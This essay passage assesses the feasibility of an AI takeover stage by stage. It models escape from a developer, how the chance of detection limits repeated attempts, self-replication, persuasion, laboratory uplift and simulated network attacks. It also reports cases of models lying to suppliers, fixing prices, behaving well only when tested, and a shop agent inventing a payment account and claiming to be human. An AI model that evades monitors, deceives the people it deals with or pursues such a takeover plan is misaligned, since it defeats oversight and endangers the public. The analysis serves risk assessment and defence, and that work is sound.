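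Critics of takeover stories often point to how long real projects take. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Much of that time probably went on budgets, politics and waiting for suppliers, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly such projects could be done. They do show that organisations with good simulators and strong reasons to save money still test what they build.

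An AI might not need to master any particular technology, because it could use molecular machines, engineered organisms, fusion or something nobody has thought of, and one of these might need very little testing. If twenty candidates each had a 5 per cent chance of needing so little, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but many of the candidates would depend on the same guesses about how new materials behave. The AI would also have to recognise the easy candidate before spending its time and money on the others.

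Bostrom's reply could lower some scores under physical infrastructure, because matter, unlike an opponent, doesn't look for the weak point in a design. A plan can also be robust against people if it works whatever they do, but usually only a side that is already much stronger has such a plan. An AI still on its developer's computers is the weaker side and depends on the developer overlooking something. So robust design helps the AI less with its escape than with anything it builds later.

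### How much a little data can reveal

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) tells a story in which people receive a message from outside their universe at one bit per second. After about five hours, they notice that it has begun to repeat approximately, starting at the 16,385th bit. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and guess that it is a picture with four colours. They then see that neighbouring groups are more alike in one direction than in the other, which wouldn't happen in a flat picture on a symmetrical grid. The senders are less intelligent than the people studying them, who eventually learn enough to build machines in the senders' universe and escape their own.

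The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost, says the moral is that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but still extremely inefficiently in absolute terms. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a superintelligence watching an apple fall in front of a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

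titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, calls this passage wrong or at least misleading in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Three frames give three positions, and a curve of constant acceleration can be drawn through any three positions, so the observer can't even test whether the acceleration is constant until the fourth frame. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are smaller than one part in a billion, which is far too small for a webcam to record.

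Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the AI's hypotheses, possibly behind Newton's theory. But an AI with a plan has to act on one hypothesis. The choice doesn't matter for the apple, because both theories predict the same fall. But rival hypotheses about a beaker of newly invented proteins could predict quite different results, and the AI would have to mix the proteins to find out which was right.

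The story is more convincing about laws of nature than about local facts. Gravity affects every falling object, so almost any video contains some evidence about it, but a night guard's rota affects very little. Suppose the guard could be following any of 1,024 equally likely rotas. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so an AI needs the answers to ten of them to identify the right rota. A billion frames of falling apples would not provide any of those answers.

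A cleverer observer would learn more from indirect clues. It might infer part of the rota from the times at which the guard posts on social media, and a human burglar wouldn't have the patience to do that for every guard in a city. But the observer would still need some clue to work from. The senders in Yudkowsky's story keep transmitting information about their own world, apparently without considering what the receivers will infer from it. A developer can be more careful about what its AI sees, so the story is weaker support for the claim that an AI could work out how to escape than for the claim that it could work out physics.

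### Practice on other people's cases

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research on human experts, including the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, something felt wrong to him, and he ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. He first put his decision down to extrasensory perception, but in a later interview he worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire.

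The lieutenant's feeling came from practice, but practice teaches people only if they find out how well they did. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experts perform well, including weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters, and those in which they perform badly, including court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. An analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right, and the next case may be very different from the last.

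An AI attempting a takeover is at less of a disadvantage from its lack of experience than one might expect when it has to judge potential recruits or guess what a foreign government is thinking, because many experienced people aren't very good at this either. But if decades in the job haven't taught human analysts to predict a government, the AI may not learn much about how to do it from their files.

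Sotala's main reply to the critics is that a learner can get feedback without taking part. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up and try to understand what they missed. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, emails and forum posts, predicting each reply and checking it. It could also study a vast number of them at once. Sotala thinks an AI could learn social interaction, software security and mathematics largely this way, but would probably need new experiments to learn physics.

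Software security and mathematics matter most for independence and compute, social skill for money and influence, and physics for physical infrastructure. So Sotala's division fits the late-knowledge claim fairly well, although he wasn't writing about the order of steps in a takeover.

Recorded cases have gaps, however. A published chess game includes every move, but a company's account of a break-in leaves out the alarms that the burglar never set off. Records also can't show directly how a security team would respond to something nobody has tried, such as an AI tampering with its own training. The AI would have to reason from similar cases, and it couldn't check its answer without making the attempt.

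In another of Sotala's examples, a professor used three quantities (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. He was largely right, but he did not know how that particular government would behave under pressure, and it closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. Sotala points out that the professor could add the government's caution to his next model. That works for an economist, but an AI whose plan depended on guessing a government's behavior might not get to make a second model.

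### How far ahead an AI could see

Even complete data about the present would go only so far. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, a forecast remains useful for

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

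where λ is the rate at which errors grow, ln is the natural logarithm and the tolerance is the largest error that the forecaster can accept. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately makes the initial error a thousand times smaller. This lengthens the horizon by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ.

Suppose that errors double every day, so that their growth rate λ is about 0.69 per day. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error then extends the forecast by about ten days. Seeing a hundred days further ahead would require reducing the initial error by a factor of about 10³⁰. A more intelligent forecaster may measure and calculate better, but λ is a property of the system and stays the same. Weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than looking up what the weather is usually like.

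It is less clear whether people are chaotic in this sense. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can be, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, though they describe its effect on the whole brain as at least partly an unsolved problem. If behaviour is unpredictable in this way, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for long. Nobody has measured λ for political decision-making, so the formula is only an analogy when applied to politics.

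Forecasters can still predict averages in simpler chaotic systems. An AI that sells to a million customers only needs to know roughly how many will buy, so chaos hardly affects the money stage. It matters more when a plan depends on what one official will do on a particular evening, as it does in several steps of the influence and decisive action stages.

Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility, but he doesn't think it would need one. Expert game players respond to each new position better than their opponents do, rather than working out the whole game before the first move. Similarly, an AI that watched events closely and corrected its course would need to predict events only until its next correction. If errors doubled daily and the AI could correct them every evening, it could follow a plan for years without predicting more than a day ahead.

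People don't seem to have reached the limits of prediction. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events, the best participants' forecasts for 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other participants' forecasts for 100 days ahead, though the best participants had no special expertise on most of the questions. This is good evidence that better thinking can let people predict considerably further ahead. But these forecasters were watching events rather than trying to change them, and no government was trying to mislead them specifically.

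Adjusting a plan along the way works as long as the AI can see what is happening, change course in time and survive its mistakes. It can meet all three conditions when building up a business, but may not meet any of them in a coup. An AI can adjust a price every hour, but it can't recall a pathogen after the first week if the disease is spreading in the wrong way.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, argue that the advantage from extra intelligence shrinks as the time horizon lengthens. They argue that AI could far outdo people at writing a program, where the result comes quickly, but would have a smaller lead in running a company or a country. People helped by AI systems with short-term goals might therefore be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

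This is encouraging about the last stages, where strategy matters most, but less so about the early ones, because a thief finds out almost immediately whether a theft has worked. A long-term plan can also be made up mostly of short-term tasks. An AI that was slightly better than its rivals at each month's tasks could gain a large lead in ten years without a ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman's conclusion also holds only if the short-term systems stay on people's side, which they fail to do in *AI 2027* and in Part II of Christiano's post.

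### What sixty tries can do

*Limits to Learning* goes further than the other critics, arguing that an AI would have to learn how to take over the world "by trying and conspicuously failing". It points out that Arctic explorers starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of building igloos and hunting local animals, and that the engineers of the moon landing were free to fail at building rockets until they had enough data. The AI couldn't decide to fail discreetly, it argues, because it would have no experience of doing that either.

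The last point is hasty. Fraud and espionage are well documented, so an AI has plenty of discreet behaviour to imitate. The essay also treats all failures alike, although an AI can retry some steps, such as a freelance job, and must succeed at others, such as a coup, on the first attempt.

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent chance per try, sixty tries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An AI that is quite bad at a step can therefore get through it by repeating it, but will probably fail if it has only one try.

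The sixty tries also leave about 57 failures. If people have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each failure, the chance that they notice none of the 57 is only about 56 per cent. The AI can improve on this by stopping at its first success. If people notice each failure with probability q, and the first one they notice ends the plan, the AI's chance of succeeding before then is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Chance that people notice a failure | Chance of success before they notice one |
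|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the first failure always ends the plan, so the step is one-shot. Most real steps fall in between. Monitoring that misses most failures can still help a lot, since raising the chance of noticing a failure from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the AI's chance of success by more than half.

These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the odds stay the same. Neither assumption is safe.

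| Assumption about the tries | Chance of at least one success in sixty |
|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each time | 95% |
| Even odds that the method can't work at all; otherwise 10% each time | 50% |
| Starts at 5%, and each failure cuts the odds by a tenth | 40% |

In the second row, the average chance on the first try is still 5 per cent, but if the method can't work, all sixty tries fail for the same reason. The third row describes a defender who learns something from every attempt, even without realising who is behind it. An AI can learn too. If each failure instead raised its chance of success by a tenth, about twenty tries would give it a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The outcome of a contest therefore depends on which side learns more from each failure.

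Theft, fraud and freelance work come closest to the favourable assumptions. They offer many targets, who rarely warn one another, so the AI can tolerate a low success rate. Recruiting helpers is similar until the press reports that the AI has approached someone.

The escape from the developer also comes early, but it lacks these advantages. Every attempt is against the same developer, which may keep logs. If the developer notices something odd, it can search those logs and may find earlier failed attempts that nobody had spotted. The AI may still get to practise in training, as Sable does, but the developer also learns from training what to look for.

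A failed batch uses up time and materials. If the AI has hired a laboratory, the staff also see every failure and may start asking what the experiments are for. An AI with its own laboratory could keep failures from outsiders.

The decisive action is the hardest step to repeat, because an open attack is hard to miss. Suppose an AI must complete four repeatable steps, each with the 84 per cent chance of success from the first row of the table of detection rates, and then make a single strike with a 5 per cent chance of success. It would reach the strike in about half of all cases and complete the takeover in about 2.5 per cent.

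An AI that knew these odds would probably wait. It could use its early gains to improve its odds or, like the AIs in *AI 2027*, put off the strike until it could survive a failure. An AI that misjudged its chances, or feared a rival would move first, might strike anyway. On these invented numbers, nineteen strikes would fail for every one that succeeded, and a failed strike with an engineered pathogen could still kill a great many people.

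## Experiments on single stages

The calculations at the end of the last section used invented odds. Researchers have measured some real ones by giving AI systems a task from one stage of a takeover and counting how often they succeed. None of these experiments tests a whole plan. They can also easily leave out situated knowledge, because real towns, workshops and opponents are hard to bring into a test. A high score may therefore mean that a step is easy, or only that the test left out what makes it hard.

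### Money: running a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether language models could run a small business for months. They chose this task partly because an AI would need capital in many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers. The model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It looks for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2.

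No single task in running a simulated vending-machine business is difficult, but the models of early 2025 often lost track of what they were doing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the test. Yet in one run it acted as if its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to fill the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Knowing more about which snacks sell in San Francisco wouldn't have prevented these errors.

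The test needed little such knowledge anyway. Another language model, GPT-4o, made up each product's normal price, its sales at that price and how sharply sales fell when the price rose. It also wrote the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real firms from a search engine. A second AI agent stocked the machine. The local tastes were therefore GPT-4o's guesses, and a model trained on much the same text may be unusually good at predicting those guesses.

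Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, and it used what it learned from them to make *Vending-Bench 2* harder than the first version. The simulation lasts a year, suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Newer models don't always do better, as Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $2,000 less than Opus 5.

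These are large gains on $500, but Epoch AI's page on the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times what Astra makes. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in almost five years, though scores on AI tests rarely rise at a steady rate for that long.

Weaker models tend to trust people too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda, and that it paid one supplier before receiving the details of the order and then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. Stronger models haggle, and several of them lie. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower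 prices. In another run, it invented a quote and the new supplier matched it. These bluffs may have worked because the simulated suppliers lacked local knowledge. A real wholesaler has a fair idea of what its rivals charge and could phone one of them to check.

Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly for a different reason. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised that it was in Vending-Bench and remembered from the published paper that every product had a reference price, a base sales level and a set price sensitivity. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, since the test's public description warns of both. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, negotiated weakly and came twelfth.

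Fable 5.2 had, in a sense, read about its opponent, but it did worse than models that just sold drinks. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The vending result suggests that recognising a test and knowing how to do well in it are different skills. This matters for the independence stage, where an AI has to get past its developer's tests.

#### Demand from real sales records

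*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) added back some real local knowledge by basing customer demand on six months of sales records from 99 vending machines. Each model ran 20 simulated machines across factories, offices, housing, shopping areas and campuses, and could choose from 1,372 products. The models had 180 days and 40,000 yuan, and had to learn from their own sales what people wanted at each site. Each restocking visit to a machine cost 35 yuan.

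For comparison, Shi and colleagues wrote a simple program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, restocks every week and tests small price changes. It finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol made 309,000, but the other four models made between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their twelve runs beat the program.

The program could use only information that the models could also see. A few formulas can extract the local knowledge in this test from the sales records, so it would score 1. The models' difficulty was in using that knowledge. All five chose a worse range of products than the program. Even GPT-6.1 Sol could have earned about 7 per cent more from the products it already stocked by moving them to more suitable sites, while the program was less than 3 per cent short of its own best arrangement.

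The models also showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put out more units of a product than it had, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. Kimi K3 had 2,158 units of a product that wasn't selling and ordered 80 more. Shi and colleagues warn that stock levels and outside conditions also changed during the runs, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the models failed to learn. Still, these results are a poor sign for an AI that would have to get through steps scored 3 by trial and error.

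#### Rivals that react

Neither AutoVend nor the ordinary version of Vending-Bench 2 includes competing sellers. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. Three models played four games against one another in September.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
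| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Some of the loss must come from sharing customers, so the table doesn't show how much of it comes from rivals' reactions. But the models do react to one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to fix prices, and broke 11 truces across its runs. A rival that has seen one truce broken has reason to distrust the next offer, and a model can't get this kind of adversary-specific knowledge from a sales record.

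The vending tests are most relevant to scenarios in which an AI earns money honestly. They support the low scores for money, since the knowledge that a small shop needs is easy to find. They provide little evidence about theft or fraud, which Sable also uses. Those methods would work only if the AI could fool a real bank or employer.

### Compute: copying itself in a controlled setting

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, introduced RepliBench to measure whether models could carry out parts of self-replication, which means getting a copy of themselves running on other computers. The Institute later reported that, in controlled settings, success on such parts had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

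That is a very fast rise, but a model's success rate on the parts can be much higher than its success rate on the whole task. Suppose replication takes five parts and a model has a 60 per cent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, it completes all five in about 8 per cent of attempts. The rate will be higher if the model can retry failed parts and lower if it has to avoid attracting attention.

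Controlled tests are also a poor way to learn about opponents. A company that rents out processors has its own rules for spotting stolen cards and false identities, and it changes them when somebody gets past them. An experimenter can imitate last year's rules, but can't easily imitate how staff respond when fraud is losing them money. Testers also have good reasons not to let a model attempt this on real companies. As a result, this kind of test can show that a model has the technical skill to copy itself, which is mostly general written knowledge, but not that it could keep a rented server for a month.

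This gap may matter less than it seems, because an AI needs only a few careless companies among the many that rent out processors, as in the Sable story.

The vending results also help show whether an AI could pay for its own processing. A simulated year of business costs about $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra, so Sol ends the year with well over a hundred times what it cost to run, and Astra with about nineteen times. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were about 80 times those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its assets grew only about three times as much. An AI that was short of processors might therefore do best to have a cheaper model run the business.

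Those profits were simulated, and the fees are what a developer charges for using a model on its own machines, whose cost it can spread over millions of customers. An escaped copy would have to rent enough processors to hold the whole model and pay for them even when they sat idle. Still, the margins are wide enough that processing costs probably wouldn't stop an AI that had found a real business as profitable as the simulated one.

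### Influence: one conversation with a stranger

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people recruited online. In three of the four studies, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again.

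The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their pay depended partly on how well they did compared with the AI, and the best performer won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | The AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
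| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Few people know an opponent in such detail. The coaching made no clear difference, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

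The debaters lacked the AI's speed. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

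The AI won by supplying a great deal of general information quickly, a method with a knowledge score of 0. It beat people with years of practice, including canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. This is evidence that persuasion doesn't always depend on tacit skill. But the canvassers had developed their skill mostly by using their voices, faces and timing, and the experiment only let them type.

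In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

#### Whether this is political influence

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity study got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and it isn't known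 whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Persuading a stranger once doesn't test most of the local knowledge that political influence needs. Somebody who wants a law passed has to find out which committee members are undecided, what each owes to whom, and which of them will take a call this week. In the experiment, the software found the listener, the debaters had already picked the issue, and the listener was paid to stay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI may not be able to reach the people it wants to persuade, and that its lead over human strangers "may not extend to persuaders their audience already knows and trusts".

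The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which suggests that its lead might also be smaller among officials. Knowledge varies little among participants in an online survey compared with the gap between them and a minister's senior adviser. If the AI persuades people mainly by telling them things they didn't know, it may have much less to offer someone who has worked on the subject for twenty years. That adviser would also notice more of its false claims, which participants in the study mostly missed.

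The experiment is better evidence about elections, where a campaign only needs to shift the average. The AI's lead held for all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 groups of people that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it didn't depend on finding the right person. But a real campaign has an opponent, who may also use an AI, and no participant heard from both sides. The Omegas' election campaigns scored 3 because rivals respond, so the experiment doesn't change that score.

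No persuader in these studies had as much information about its listeners as Agent-5 in *AI 2027* has about the officials it advises. A test closer to that scenario would measure how much an AI's advice sways someone who has relied on that AI for a year.

### Physical work: beginners in a laboratory

Critics of takeover scenarios most expect reading to fall short in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

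Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent and 12 per cent.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large benefit or harm from the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The partial results are more favourable to the models. People who had them were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

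The results for individual tasks give less clear support for the importance of tacit knowledge. Experts had expected keeping cells alive to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it takes careful handling and an eye for healthy cells, but it was one of the easier tasks. More than half of the internet group managed it, as did 69 per cent of the group with language models. People struggled much more with a task that required them to choose the right pieces of DNA. The knowledge needed for that choice is written down, but the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong, and later models may get it right.

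Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video can show movements that text can't describe, so some of what people call tacit knowledge may just be easier to show than to write down. In Collins's terms, it would be closer to relational knowledge than to knowledge that only a body can hold.

The trial also made several things easier than they would be in a takeover. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, could try each task as often as they liked, and had no reason to hide their work. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

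In another respect, the trial was harder than the scenarios, because it used beginners. An AI with money wouldn't choose a beginner, and in the scenarios Sable and Prometheus get trained researchers to do their bench work. The trial tests what happens when an AI can't get such people. It doesn't show whether an AI could direct an experienced technician through work that was new to both of them.

#### Later models and trained people

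In a more recent exercise that comes closer to this, Anthropic asked teams that included specialists to work on demanding scientific problems with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, and graders judged their written reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's November 2026 results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

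The company's explanation is that the model is good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging how new an idea is and which technical details matter. Senior researchers learn to make those judgements by seeing projects fail. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the low feasibility marks are only the graders' opinion, though the graders presumably know what usually goes wrong.

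AI systems may also come to need less human help with physical tasks. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it never trained for, including unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube, and that it did better on a simulated two-armed robot than most systems built for the purpose. These are a company's claims about its own product, and unscrewing a bottle cap is much simpler than factory work. But the claims suggest that an AI could acquire some physical skill from general training, without long practice on each machine.

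### Decisive action: a simulated attack on a network

No one can safely test a decisive action. The nearest substitute is The Last Ones, an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute has a model attack a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps in nine groups that ends when the attacker takes sensitive data from a protected database. In April 2026 the Institute reported that a model had completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 runs, and by May the figure was 6 of 10.

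Ten runs are too few to show how much changed in a month. Even if nothing had improved, a difference at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. But even 3 out of 10 is impressive for such a long chain. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate above 98 per cent on each one to finish 6 runs in 10.

The exercise requires some local knowledge, because the model has to discover how the network is laid out. This would score 1, since the model can find out by inspecting the network. The exercise would also require adversary-specific knowledge only if someone was defending the network against the model. The description in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* mentions a goal, a set of machines and a chain of steps, but no security team that responds. The exercise's own score measures how far the model gets,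 regardless of how easily a defender could detect the attack.

Attentive defenders could change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of its attacks when nobody is watching, each of the 32 steps is equally likely to be noticed, and the defenders stop the attack as soon as they notice anything.

| Chance that defenders notice a step | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
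| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Real defenders miss most individual steps and often take days to act on the ones they notice. An attacker that knows it is being watched can also work more quietly. The table shows only that a long chain is sensitive to small chances of detection, and that a test without defenders leaves out the chance of detection, which is the number that matters most. Real intrusions are better evidence on this point because the victims were free to respond.

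Breaking into one company is more like Sable's theft of processors early in its story than like a pandemic or a coup, and it isn't much like the final step of any of the eight scenarios. The closest match among the late steps is Sable's attack on rival AI companies, which only partly succeeds. The exercise is therefore better evidence that an AI could get compute than that it could defeat a government.

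### What the experimenters supplied

Each experiment gives the AI something that it would have to find for itself in a takeover.

| Stage | What the experiment supplied | What the AI still had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A machine, a place to put it and simulated suppliers | What sells, which it could learn from its own records |
| Compute | A controlled setting in place of a real company's fraud checks | How to operate computers |
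| Influence | A listener who was paid to stay, and an issue | Facts about public policy |
| Physical infrastructure | A stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts | How to guide a beginner's hands |
| Decisive action | A network to attack, with no credit for staying hidden | How the network was laid out |

The compute, influence and decisive action stages look easier in these tests than they would be in the real world, where the AI would face a fraud department, a rival campaign or a security team. The experiments replace each of these opponents with something that doesn't learn from the AI's attempts, so the tasks would score 0 or 1. Current models are very good at such tasks, but that doesn't show that they could do a step that scores 3.

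Money is a more complicated case. In AutoVend, which used real sales records, most of the models did worse than a short program. We can't attribute this to the real data alone, because AutoVend also had more machines, more products and a charge for every visit. But the results suggest that an AI can be given local knowledge and fail to use it, which the knowledge score doesn't account for.

The laboratory trial is the only one of these experiments in which the AI gave little measurable help, even though the participants had all the equipment they needed. But the trial tested old models helping beginners, and a takeover would probably involve neither, so the result does not confirm that physical work is the hard part.

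These tests therefore can't show whether the most demanding steps come late. At face value, they suggest that attacking a network is easier than working at a laboratory bench, but the network test had no opponent and the laboratory test had no skilled worker. The network test would be the easiest to improve. The Institute could run the same 32 steps against a human security team allowed to change its defences, and the drop from 6 in 10 would give a first estimate of how much adversary-specific knowledge matters.

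## AI agents in the real world

Companies have also put AI agents among real customers, officials and security teams, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. Unlike most controlled tests, these cases include people who react to what the agents do. The evidence is still limited, because most of the agents were under test and nobody has found one that was seeking a takeover. But the agents did things that resemble the early stages of a takeover, such as earning money, entering other people's computers and dealing with officials.

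### Shops and cafés

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, which is a poor result as a test of the money stage.

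Claudius did well when it could find what it needed through a web search. Asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It did worse with facts about the office. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. People pointed out both facts, so Claudius didn't need to discover them itself, but it left the price of the cola unchanged. It announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days.

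Other mistakes had little to do with the office. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. One day it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Customers noticed most of these errors quickly because they ran into them directly.

The shop improved later that year with newer models and better tools. According to Anthropic's second report on the experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. With written procedures, an AI can use part of what a shopkeeper learns through practice without having to practice itself.

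An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused.

The two agents still struggled with customers who set out to fool them. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When an employee made a false claim about a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that a man called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the vending agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run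 Store* (2026).

The onion law and the minimum wage would score only 0 or 1, because anyone can look them up, though Claudius and Seymour Cash didn't check. Dealing with people like the reporters scores 3, because they can keep changing their approach until something works. The low scores for making money in the scenarios therefore assume that customers mostly deal in good faith.

#### A shop in San Francisco

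In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with three human employees. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the fees for running the AI were also about $20,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* article, says that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. The two reports conflict, and one of them may have mistaken the balance for the loss.

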